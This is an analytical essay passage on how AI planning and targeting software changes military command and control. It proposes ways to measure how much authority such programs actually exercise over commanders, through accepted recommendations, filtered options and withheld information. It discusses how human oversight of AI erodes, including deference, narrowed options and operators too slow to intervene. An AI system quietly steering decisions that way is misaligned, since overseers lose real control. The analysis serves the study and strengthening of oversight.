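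The claim that all three dimensions shift is an inference. Richard and colleagues derive it from the properties of agentic systems and illustrate it with invented scenarios, but they did not measure any headquarters before and after it adopted such a system. When discussing their wider argument about testing methods, they acknowledge that they inferred most of the difficulties and that no empirical testing has taken place. Each mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect could vary enormously. An agent that only drafts summaries for one officer might hardly shift the organization on any dimension.

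Some of the shifts may also be away from edge C2. Suppose five planners used to discuss their work freely, so that any of ten pairs could talk. If each planner now deals only with an orchestrating program, there are only five links, all to the program. Interaction has become more centralized, even if the program's memory gives everyone more information than before.

Counting machines as entities can also make decision rights appear to shift when the people's rights have not changed. On the ELICIT measure of decision rights, the invented hierarchy scored 0.29, because 5 of its 17 members held them. Adding an orchestrator and seven subagents that each make some decisions raises the score to 13/25, or 0.52. If the analyst treats those eight programs as a single entity, the score is 6/18, or 0.33. An analyst who extends the model to machines has to report which programs count as separate entities,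 and should probably give the score for people alone beside the combined one.

### The objection from responsibility

Many officers would object to saying that a machine holds a decision right. The Australian military doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote lists responsibility, authority and accountability as the three things a commander has. In these officers' view, the three belong together, so whoever receives the power to decide must also answer for its use, and a court martial cannot try a program. They would conclude that the right always belongs to a person, who uses the machine as an instrument, much as the occupant of a room uses a thermostat.

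Hepworth and colleagues accept that humans must remain accountable, but they want to replace "meaningful human control", in which a person directly oversees a machine and can intervene, with "meaningful human command". Under meaningful human command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and gives the machine authority to act within them. They also doubt that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment.

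The main illustration is a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses the partly concealed one. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It first slows down to avoid raising dust, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the decision partway through and approves it.

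The story shows why who decides should be described separately from who answers for the result. The vehicle decided on the detour, and the commander's approval came too late to affect whether or when it set off. The commander would still have had to answer for the result if the soldier had died on the way. Saying that the commander held the decision right throughout would preserve the chain of accountability but hide the fact that the vehicle chose the detour. The story can't show that a real machine would judge such a situation well, since its writers determined what the vehicle would do.

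The best reply to the objection is that the approach space describes who decides, and an analyst can use it without settling who is responsible. Richard and colleagues make a similar point when they call their account of C2 "agnostic" about who performs each function. They can therefore describe a function moving from a person to a machine before anyone has established whether doctrine permits the move. They are not quite consistent about this, because they open with the US military definition, which requires a designated commander, and only the functional definition is agnostic.

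The reply works for description, but it omits an important difference between human and machine subordinates. When a brigade commander lets a battalion commander choose a route, the battalion commander becomes answerable for the choice, and the brigade commander usually remains answerable for delegating it. When the brigade commander leaves the choice to a program, no new person becomes answerable. Two forces could therefore have the same position in the cube while one has far fewer people who can be held to account for each decision.

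Some researchers would go further and delegate responsibility as well. *Cyber C2* (2024) argues that operations in computer networks move so fast that machines must make at least the lowest-level decisions themselves. It calls deliberately delegating "authority, responsibility and competency" to machines a necessary and "perhaps confronting" implication, and cites research suggesting there may be a legally sound way to do it. If the law allowed this, the objection would be weaker, though someone would still have to explain what it means for a program to bear responsibility.

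Until then, an analyst can keep using the model and record responsibility separately. For each important decision, the record would list who or what made it, who could have overridden it at the time and who must answer for it. For the detour around the fallen tree, it would show that the vehicle made the decision, nobody could have overridden it while the link was down, and the commander must answer for it.

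## Describing human command and machine control in the three dimensions

The driverless vehicle that took a detour was one machine making one decision. A commander might instead set aims and limits for a whole force and leave software to work out what each unit should do. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) makes a detailed proposal of this kind. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, produced the study, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored it.

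Mosaic warfare replaces some large, expensive units with many small ones that a commander can combine in different ways. For example, a frigate and several unmanned vessels might do the work of three destroyers. An enemy finds it harder to guess what the force will do, but the force's own staff has far more units to manage. Clark and colleagues therefore propose what they call human command and machine control.

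### How the mosaic arrangement works

The process has six steps:

1. The commander decides on an overall approach, then enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
2. The program identifies the units it can reach, and the commander chooses which of them to make available.
3. The program asks these units for bids. A bid covers how far away the unit is, what it can do and what condition it is in. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app looking for a driver.
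4. The program proposes one or more courses of action, which specify the units for each task, their tactics and their movements.
5. The commander approves one, or changes the tasks and runs the program again.
6. The staff sends the units their orders, a job the program might later take over. Units report when they finish or when something prevents them from finishing.

Communications also determine who commands whom. Military leaders usually choose a command structure and then try to build a network that supports it. Clark and colleagues do the reverse, so the program matches units to whichever commander can reach them. If jamming splits a force, the program divides it into cells, each under its own commander, who may be quite junior. This stretches the term "human command", because the program helps settle roles and relationships, which Alberts and Hayes listed as a command function.

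The necessary software did not exist in 2020, so the researchers ran three wargames with a simplified stand-in and assumed that engineers had solved the main problems of logistics, communications, AI and autonomy. The mosaic teams issued orders faster and more consistently than a team that planned in the traditional way. However, the mosaic side had more players, and neither side faced a live opponent.

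### A task group on the three axes

Suppose a task group has to escort merchant ships through a strait. It has three warships from one country, three crewed aircraft from another and six drones from a third, and all three countries have agreed to put their forces under one commander. The commander enters four tasks into a planning program: escort the merchant ships, search the channel for mines, watch a hostile port and stand by for rescues. No unit may go within five miles of the coast, and at least one warship must stay with the merchant ships. The program collects bids and proposes three plans. The commander chooses one, and the program sends each unit instructions on where to go, when to go and what to do there.

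To place this group in the approach space, an analyst could count each ship, aircraft and drone as one entity. Suppose each could make ten kinds of decision by itself and has given up eight, keeping only those about its own safety and machinery. The drones' owners gave up these decisions for them. Suppose also that the full picture consists of 60 facts. The program holds all of them, the commander has looked at 20, and each unit receives 6 with its orders. Units communicate only with the program.

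The analyst can treat the program as the commander's tool and count its links and facts as the commander's, or treat it as a fourteenth member of the group.

| Measure | Program as tool | Program as entity |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights, single organization: members who can assign units ÷ all members | 1/13 = 0.08 | 2/14 = 0.14 |
| Decision rights, collective: decisions the units have given up ÷ all their decisions | 96/120 = 0.80 | 96/120 = 0.80 |
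| Interaction: pairs in direct contact ÷ all pairs | 12/78 = 0.15 | 13/91 = 0.14 |
| Information: average share of the facts each member has | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Counting the program as an entity nearly doubles the first score, although no crew gains any rights. It barely changes the other scores, but it corrects a mistake about the commander. If the program is counted only as a tool, the commander appears to have all 60 facts, including 40 the commander has never looked at.

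The program has all the facts, the commander has a third of them and each unit has a tenth. Information is therefore broad for the program but narrow for everyone who acts on it, and the averages for information don't describe anyone in the group.

NATO defines this dimension by need, and by that measure the units look much better off. A crew that only carries out instructions may need just the six facts it receives, which would give it a perfect score. If it lost contact and had to choose its own task, it might need thirty, and its score would fall to 0.20 although it knew as much as before. A high score on this measure may therefore only mean that the units have very little to decide.

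When scoring interaction, it is better to treat the program in the strait as a participant than as equipment that connects the units, because it selects what each unit receives. If an analyst treated it as equipment and it forwarded every report to every unit, all 78 pairs would count as connected and the score would be 1. That would be reasonable for a telephone exchange, which passes on whatever its callers say.

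### High on one decision-rights scale and low on the other

The task group is highly centralized on the single-organization scale because few of its members hold decision rights. It is near the far end of the collective scale because its units have given up most of their decision rights. Both scores are correct, so reporting only one would mislead the reader.

This conflict can also arise without machines, since three battalions under one headquarters would score high on one scale and low on the other. But software makes such positions practical for much larger and more varied forces. The twelve units have given up 96 decisions between them, and many of these must be made again whenever the situation changes. A human staff making them all would soon fall behind and have to hand some back to the crews. A program might make them in seconds, so the commander would have much less reason to delegate.

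None of the five named approaches fits the group. The units have given up enough rights for collaborative C2, but they did not help write the plan and can't adjust it with one another. They have almost no direct contact and know little beyond their own tasks, which is closer to de-conflicted C2. Under SAS-065's two-out-of-three rule, the overall rating would probably be de-conflicted. A drone may be searching the water ten minutes ahead of a warship whose crew depends completely on the search, yet that rating suggests units that only stay out of each other's way.

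The program forms the teams here, and no crew could have done so. But because the teams form around a task and dissolve when it is done, an observer who only watched the units move might mistake this for edge C2. The clearest description would give both decision-rights scores and list separately what the program, the commander and the units decide and know.

### Approval, veto, lost links and bargaining

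Small changes to the arrangement can make a large practical difference that the scores don't always reflect. The program counts as an entity in the table.

| Version | Decision rights, single organization | Decision rights, collective |
|---|---|---|
| The commander chooses a whole plan | 2/14 = 0.14 | 0.80 |
| The commander approves each assignment | 1/14 = 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Assignments go ahead unless the commander vetoes them | 2/14 = 0.14 | 0.80 |
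| All links to the units fail, and each decides for itself | 12/14 = 0.86 | 0 |
| Each unit has its own program, and the programs bargain | 13/19 = 0.68 | 0.80 |

If the commander has to approve each assignment, the program can only make suggestions and the score falls by half. Yet this may not tighten human control. The commander might approve moving a drone away from the hostile port, and a minute later approve moving the aircraft that was also watching it. Each move makes sense alone, but together they leave the port unwatched. Reviewing a whole plan would make the gap easier to notice.

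The version with a veto resembles the collaborative arrangement in which subordinates' direct agreements go ahead unless a superior objects, except that the commander is supervising a program. In both cases, the superior may not have time to consider every item. The program could mark the most important assignments, but then it would also determine what the commander reviews. The group's position would be the same whether the commander had ten seconds or ten hours to object, because none of the three dimensions includes time. Alberts's table of autonomy has a column for whether someone can override the machine, but it also leaves out how long they have to do it.

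When the links fail, the two decision-rights scores move in opposite directions. The group looks almost peer-to-peer as an organization, but as a collective it no longer has any common authority. Clark and colleagues would try to avoid this by forming cells around whoever can still communicate and by giving units models to predict what the others are doing.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates such predictions with a fictional US Army major whose communications are jammed. Her software offers three new plans. It predicts that nearly every unit will have one of them, a more cautious plan, among its top choices, so the units could all choose it without communicating. Another plan is better, but a distant battalion probably doesn't know enough about the situation to consider it. Another officer gets a very short message through to the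 battalion, and the units carry out the better plan.

The researchers, most of whom work at a US Army laboratory, compare this to the nineteenth-century Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who trained officers to predict each other's actions without direct communication. Both cases are hard to describe in the approach space, because a group that has trained together and a group of strangers would have the same interaction score if their radios failed, though only the first might stay coordinated. An analyst could count shared training and models as information, but the measures researchers have used count only facts that people receive or know. The story shows why such predictions might fail, since the distant battalion has different data and would probably reach a different conclusion, but it isn't evidence that software can make them.

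In the last version, each of the twelve units has its own program, and the programs negotiate how to divide the tasks. Clark and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that more capable units would allow a simpler central program. The group now has 19 members: the commander, six crews and twelve programs. If every program can contact every other, the commander can contact all twelve, and each crew can contact its own unit's program, 84 of the 171 possible pairs are in contact and the interaction score is 0.49.

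The scores for the people alone are very different. Of the seven people, only the commander can assign units, which gives a score of 1/7, or 0.14, and no two people are in direct contact. A combined score hides that the programs look rather like an edge organization while the crews are as isolated as in conflicted C2.

It is also doubtful that the programs are at the edge. Edge C2 requires entities to allocate decision rights among themselves as events unfold, but here a designer has already written the rules for comparing bids. If the rules reward saving fuel, the aircraft will seldom win a task, even an urgent one.

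### Stakes and the choice of options

The measures of decision rights count every decision equally. Suppose the commander lets the program make eleven of the day's twelve assignments and keeps the right to decide which warship stays with the merchant ships. By these measures, the program would have 92 per cent of the authority over assignments. But if a mistake with the drones wastes an hour and a mistake with the warship loses the convoy, the commander has kept the decision that matters most. An analyst could weight decisions by their consequences, but would have to estimate those consequences for each mission.

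Control over options is at least as important. If each of the twelve units can do any of the four tasks, there are 4¹², or 16,777,216, possible sets of assignments, before counting routes and timing. The commander's limits rule out some of them, and the program shows the commander three of the rest. The program has therefore made most of the selection by the time the commander makes the final decision.

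In the mosaic wargames, the stand-in program also gave players three courses of action. Players could reject all three, change the tasks and run the program again, but they could not write a plan themselves. The designers chose this rule to stop players from falling back on familiar tactics. Players tended to accept the proposals without much analysis and focused on a single score the program gave each one.

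This is weak evidence about real commanders, because the stand-in described its units so simply that players had little to analyse. Players could also change the priorities, the estimate of the enemy and the preference for crewed or unmanned units, and see how the proposals changed. When a plan was unusual, they often questioned it and asked for explanations that the stand-in could not give.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that human approval or veto of a specific strike comes far too late to keep people in control. They are right if that is all a person does. The objection is weaker for the task group, where the commander has already set the tasks and limits and chosen which units the program may use. But it still applies to everything that happens between those inputs and the three plans.

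The quality of human attention also matters. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of meaningful human control to C2 software. On this view, someone who presses a button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, is not exercising acceptable control. The paper describes how US Army commanders now check that their subordinates understand. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and in a back brief they explain in detail how they will carry out their part.

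The task group has no such conversations. A program could restate the commander's aims, but the crews, who might notice that a plan won't work, never discuss it with anyone. The interaction dimension can in principle reflect this loss, because Alberts and Hayes included the quality of interactions in it, but a count of links or messages can't show it.

The dimensions can also cover the choice of options, if the analyst lists "selecting the plans that the commander sees" as a decision right and assigns it to the program. This is a small extension, because SAS-050 already counted the right to determine that there is a decision to make. Time and stakes, which determine how much a decision right matters, are harder to fit in, and the analyst has to record them separately.

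### The Australian concept

The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019) divides the work in a similar way for operations after 2035. Its central idea is "Hierarchical Command – Agile Control". Commanders determine what a force should achieve, and controllers, who may be people or machines, determine how. Only people can command, because command carries legal authority and accountability.

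In the mosaic arrangement, a commander approves the program's plan before anyone carries it out. Australian controllers could decide how to achieve a mission without such approval, and control could move between them during the operation. In one example, an operations centre directs a region's air and missile defences. If the enemy destroys the centre, the remaining ships, aircraft and ground units direct one another. If missiles threaten the ships, a destroyer with a better view of the attack may take control until a more suitable unit understands the situation well enough to replace it.

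The concept's developers considered letting command move around too, but decided this would weaken the unity and clarity of command. *Cyber C2* describes the concept as Australia's response to the call for agile C2. This is only partly right, because the Australian Defence Force explicitly rejected agility in command.

The Australian concept would need two positions in the approach space, one for command and one for control, because a single position would describe neither. Command stays close to the single-organization corner, where one person holds the rights, while control may move a long way in one afternoon. Scoring the two separately would also help with the task group, because it would show that the commander sets every task and limit while the program makes nearly all the assignments.

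Even separate scores would miss some changes. Suppose the program assigns all the units in the morning, and the captain of one warship takes over at noon. Control has passed from a machine to a person, but the score for control stays at 0.07 because it depends only on how many members control assignments, which is one of the 14 both before and after.

The Australian concept has four categories that would help here:

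- **Full human control:** a person controls everything the machine does.
- **Human in the loop:** the machine does some of the work, but a person has to complete the task.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine does all the work, but a person can stop it or change the result before it finishes.
- **Human starts the loop:** a person sets the limits and starts the machine, which then needs no further human involvement.

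The commander would choose among these categories when assigning control to a machine. The developers' example is control of activity in the electromagnetic spectrum, where an enemy may act too fast for people to keep up. The categories show when a person can intervene, which a position in the approach space doesn't. They don't show whether someone on the loop has enough time to intervene, or how much harm a mistake would do.

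The Australian Defence Force expects units to coordinate largely by agreement, and warns that they may disagree so badly that they fail to work together. The other proposal avoids this by putting a single program in charge of assignments, but that gives the enemy one place to attack, which is the weakness in current C2 that the Australian concept was meant to correct.

### Agent Network

Both proposals describe future forces, but Agent Network is a current programme. The US government announced it on June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The network's AI agents will give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's chief AI office leads the work with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

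The Department of War also states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By this description, it isn't machine control in Clark and colleagues' sense, because the agents give commanders options but do not assign forces to tasks. However, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary of the department's AI strategy by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the project as covering battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution". That range could include assigning units, but the summary doesn't establish that it will.

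The department's announcement gives enough information to determine only part of a position in the approach space. Formally, commanders hold all the decision rights over targets, as they would in a headquarters with no agents. The agents have broad information because they read from many systems, and what commanders know depends partly on what the agents present. The announcement doesn't cover how the agents choose or rank options, how many they leave out, or whether commanders can inspect the rejected ones. It also doesn't cover whether the agents pass work to one another, so an analyst can't score the patterns of interaction.

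Maven Smart System, an existing US military targeting and planning system, gives some idea of how such work might look. Agent Network builds on C2 technology from Palantir, which developed Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations of Maven. In them, software finds possible targets in live video and marks them with a yellow box. A user selects one, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the attack from the same screen.

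In the demonstrations, a person makes each of these selections, so a chart of formal decision rights would list none for the software. But the user starts with what the software has marked. A target it failed to detect would have no yellow box, and a busy user might never look for it. Agent Network may work differently. To find out how much its agents determine, an analyst would need to see both the options they discarded and those they showed, along with a record of how often commanders chose something else.

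## Measuring the authority that machines actually hold

Software like Maven can exercise authority by marking the targets its users choose from, even if it lacks formal authority, meaning decision rights granted by rules, orders or system design. Measuring exercised authority requires comparing what the force did with what it would have done without the software's recommendation, because the software determined an assignment only if the two differ.

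The published formulas for decision rights don't make this comparison, although a measure of exercised authority would belong on the decision-rights axis. The table lists five candidate measures. Those marked as illustrations are worked examples that apply the model's concepts to machines and don't come from the NATO studies.

| Candidate measure | Status | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights granted on paper | Published, in SAS-085's ELICIT simulations | Orders, regulations and software permissions |
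| Share of recommendations accepted | Published in similar forms, in experiments on advice | Recommendations and final decisions |
| Share of disagreements in which the machine's choice stands | Illustration | The same, plus what the person would have chosen alone |
| Share of decisions in which the program removed the person's preferred option | Illustration | The options shown, plus the person's own preferred one |
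| Share of decisions that change when someone restores withheld information | Illustration | Everything the program received and passed on, plus replayed decisions |

Rights on paper are the easiest to collect, and they help establish who is accountable for a decision. But the rules may not cover the software that matters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not extend to systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action. An analyst relying on the directive would find nothing about a program that selects the three plans a commander sees.

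### Acceptance and disagreement

Suppose the commander of the convoy task group has to approve each assignment. In one week the commander approves 190 of the program's 200 recommendations unchanged and alters 10, an acceptance rate of 95 per cent. Richard and colleagues argue that when operators approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. That may be true here, but the commander would also approve almost everything if the program usually recommended what the commander already wanted.

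Blind trials, in which the commander decides what to do in a sample of situations before seeing any recommendation, can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose the trials suggest that the commander would have chosen differently from the program in 80 of the 200 cases, and that all 10 alterations fall among those 80.

| | Commander would have chosen the same | Commander would have chosen differently | Total |
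|---|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Altered | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The program prevails in 70 of 80 disagreements, or 87.5 per cent. On paper it has no right to make a single assignment.

No one could have learned this from the acceptance rate. In another task group with the same 95 per cent rate, the commander might have disagreed with the program in only 12 cases and altered 10 of them. The program's choice would stand in 2 of the 12 disagreements, or 17 per cent. The program would have changed 1 per cent of all assignments, compared with 35 per cent in the first group.

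The figure of 87.5 per cent is the lowest that fits the first group's numbers. A commander sometimes alters a recommendation that matched the blind choice, perhaps because a new report has arrived. If 4 of the 10 alterations were like this, the program's recommendation would have stood in 74 of the 80 disagreements, or 92.5 per cent.

The figure of 80 disagreements is an estimate, since no commander has time to decide everything twice. If the commander made 50 blind choices in comparable situations and differed from the program in 20, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. The true number of disagreements could be from 53 to 107, and the program's share would range from 81 to 91 per cent.

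Deciding what counts as a disagreement is a bigger problem. Two drones may be equally close to a minefield, and the commander may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. To allow for this, the analyst can present some situations to the commander twice. If the two blind choices differ in 20 per cent of the repeats, perhaps half of the 80 disagreements reflect only the commander's inconsistency.

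The 120 agreements also do not by themselves show that the commander decided those assignments. The commander may have checked each recommendation against an independent judgment, or approved all of them without reading and happened to agree. An analyst could test this in an exercise by secretly replacing some recommendations with different but reasonable ones. If the commander approved those just as readily, the program would be determining the agreed assignments as well.

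### Better information or deference

In the invented task group, the program holds 60 facts and the commander has looked at 20. The commander might plan to send a warship through the northern channel, then see a recommendation to use the southern one because a drone has found a mine. Accepting the recommendation would be sensible and would count as one of the program's 70 victories, but the commander would have changed course because of the mine.

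A second set of blind trials, in which the commander receives all the relevant facts but no recommendation, could estimate how often this happens. If disagreements fell from 80 to 25, better information would account for about 55 of the original 80. If all 10 alterations were among the remaining 25, the commander would have accepted 15 recommendations that a fully informed commander would have rejected. These 15 are the best candidates for deference, but they don't prove it, because a commander at sea may have only one minute to absorb facts that the trial gave him twenty minutes to study.

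Some programs may deserve a high acceptance rate. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools produced courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. A commander who often deferred to such a tool could be using it well, even though the tool would be determining many of the decisions. A measure of exercised authority should therefore not be treated as a measure of misplaced trust.

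### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analyse how a superior can keep the right to decide but lose control of the decisions. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first, neither knows what any project is worth. By making an effort, the superior learns the value of every project with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e.

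The superior's preferred project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's preferred project is worth αB to the superior on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how closely their interests match. If the superior holds the formal right to choose, the superior's expected payoff is:

U = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers cases where the superior is informed and picks the best project. The second covers cases where only the subordinate is informed, so the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice might be disastrous. The last term, g(E), is the superior's disutility from the effort of becoming informed. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, despite having no formal right to decide.

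Suppose the task-group commander understands the situation well enough to choose in 30 per cent of cases, the program does so in 90 per cent, and α is 0.8. The commander makes an informed choice in 30 per cent of cases and approves the program's choice in 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. In the remaining 7 per cent, neither knows enough to act. This arrangement is worth 0.30B + 0.63 × 0.8B, or about 0.80B, before subtracting the effort of becoming informed. If the commander refused every proposal they had not independently understood, that would fall to 0.30B.

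The commander would lose little by giving the program the formal right as well. The program would then choose whenever it was informed, and the arrangement would be worth 0.9 × 0.8B + 0.1 × 0.3B, or 0.75B. This is only about 0.05B less than if the commander kept the formal right, because that right matters only when both sides are informed and want different things.

In the model, a sensible commander might check less as the program improves, because the benefit from raising E is proportional to (1 − αe)B. This is 0.28B with these figures, and it falls to about 0.06B if e rises to 0.99 and α to 0.95. Overload and urgency also reduce checking, because they make it harder for a superior to become informed. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them, and by then usually have to approve it.

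A proposal can rest on hard information, which a superior can verify, or on soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. The superior approves the proposal in both cases, so an approval can't show whether the commander was persuaded by the program's evidence or simply trusted the program's output.

The model fits software only in part. Much of it concerns initiative, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, but a program has no such motive. More worryingly, the model assumes that uninformed subordinates admit their ignorance because a bad project would hurt them too. A program loses nothing from a bad plan, and one built on a language model can recommend a plan fluently with little basis for it. Approving a program's proposals without understanding them is therefore riskier than the model implies.

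Aghion and Tirole also note a limit to their result. If one plausible project would do real harm, and the subordinate can prove which one it is, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled it out. The commander could likewise refuse any plan without proof that every route stays five miles from the coast. This preserves some control, but only over dangers the commander thought of in advance.

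### Experiments on following and overriding advice

Much of the debate about military AI concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. In recent experiments, military personnel showed less automation bias than many writers had feared.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI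 system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result shows that the source of advice matters, but it doesn't show how much authority the AI system had. Suppose 80 per cent of participants approved a strike based on information from a human officer, and 70 per cent approved the same strike based on information from the system. Participants would be averse to the system relative to the officer, but most would still have followed it. To estimate the system's authority, the researchers would also need to know how many participants would have approved the strike without any recommendation.

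Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to this by asking participants to decide before receiving any advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten trials. In most trials, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

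Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials and the public in 11.6 per cent. A summary table in the same paper gives rates about twice as high, without explanation. Cadets were almost equally likely to change their answers for an AI system and a human analyst, but they changed 8.5 per cent of answers when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not.

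To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by eye. They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These are percentages of trials, not of disagreements with the AI. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if the researchers had counted every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right or the cadet already agreed with it.

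A separate analysis covers only wrong advice and predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These figures probably still include cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI system. In the practice rounds, cadets answered correctly 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the easier trials, cadets would have yielded to the wrong advice in about 11 per cent of disagreements and the public in about 35 per cent. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the result depends on which trials the analyst counts.

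The same problem affects the figures for algorithm aversion, which were 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. The researchers counted a trial as aversion when the advice was correct and the participant didn't switch to it. Many of those participants were probably right already and had nothing to change. The similar figures are therefore weak evidence that the two groups distrusted AI equally.

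Military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar. The experiment also could not show whether people overlook dangers that a system does not flag.

The cadets' 11 per cent is far below the invented commander's 87.5 per cent, but a cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide and so recognize bad advice fairly easily. The commander has only a third of the facts and may have no way to check the advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E is much higher for the cadet, so the formal right to choose is worth more.

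### Options and information

The measures so far start with a recommendation, so they miss the selection that came before it. The program in the strait can choose among 16,777,216 sets of assignments but shows the commander three plans. Singling out one set takes 24 yes-or-no choices, and the commander's choice among three plans is equivalent to about 1.6 of them. By this count, the program makes 93 per cent of the selection. But most of the sets are absurd, such as sending every ship to watch the port, and discarding them takes little authority from anyone.

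A more useful measure would be how often the program removes the option the commander would have chosen. Suppose the commander writes a plan for each of 40 situations before seeing the three plans the program offers. If the commander's plan, or one very like it, is missing from the three in 12 situations, the program removed the preferred option 30 per cent of the time. The measure would fail if the commander had learned to think only of the kinds of plans the program usually offers. It also can't show whether the missing plans were any good. Somebody would have to compare them with the plans the program offered, preferably without using the program's own scores.

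A program can also gain influence by producing more options than people could. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike every target. At 50 a day, the system would propose 18,250 targets a year. An officer who rejected half of them would seem very independent but would still approve 9,125. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical concern and leaves open whether armies without such systems would cause less destruction.

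Control over information is harder still to measure. SAS-085's formulas measure how many facts each person received, but not who decided what to send or whether the information made a difference. An analyst could replay past decisions and include the reports that the program had filtered out. If 6 of 40 decisions changed, the filtering would have determined the outcome in 15 per cent of cases. A different officer would have to take part unless the commander had forgotten what happened the first time. The replay also can't include reports from a sensor that the program never consulted.

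Counting what appears on the screen has the opposite weakness, because people may ignore it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes an experiment in which participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggested that people may sometimes ignore the data an AI aid shows them, although most researchers assume they give it some consideration. The finding is tentative, and the pilot study recommended more rigorous experiments with better control of confounding variables. If the finding holds, a program that supplied every fact on a commander's screen might still have very little influence.

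### The assumption that someone can supervise

A commander's acceptance means something only if the commander could have refused. Richard and colleagues set out what this requires in their August 2026 paper on testing. An operator can serve as a control on a system if the operator understands it accurately and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene. A regulation can grant the authority, but not the understanding, awareness or time.

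They list this assumption about supervision among eight behind established testing methods, all of which agentic systems weaken. They assess how testers might still gather useful evidence for the other seven, but leave this one out for two reasons. It concerns the person and the system together, so testing it requires experiments with people, which fell outside their review. It also depends on whether the system behaves consistently, since nobody can judge whether an operator relies on the system too much without knowing how well it performs.

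This second reason matters for the 200 assignments. Suppose the program's choice was better in 60 of the 70 disagreements in which the commander gave way. Months later, after errors have accumulated in the program's memory, its choice might be better in only 35 of 70. It would still prevail in 87.5 per cent of disagreements, but half of the commander's concessions would now be mistakes. An experiment that found the right amount of trust in the first month would be out of date, even if nobody had installed a new version.

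A commander can also lose control while results stay good. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, more automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails. The task group might run more smoothly each month while its commander becomes less able to run it without the program. To test for this, the force could make the program fail during an exercise and measure how long the commander takes to notice, understand the situation and issue workable orders. If the commander needs twelve minutes and the ships have only five, the right to override the program would be of little use.

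### What a force would have to log

No single number covers all of this, but a force could collect most of the data. For each recommendation, it would need to record:

- what the program recommended, which options it discarded and how it scored them
- what information it received and passed on, and what the commander opened
- how long the commander had to respond, and how long the commander took
- the final decision, with reasons for every alteration and for a sample of approvals
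- the result, as far as anyone can establish it
- the software version, the contents of its memory and any standing rules about accepting its advice

The force would also need to run blind trials, trials with full information and trials with altered recommendations. These would take up commanders' time and would be hardest to run during busy periods, when people probably defer the most.

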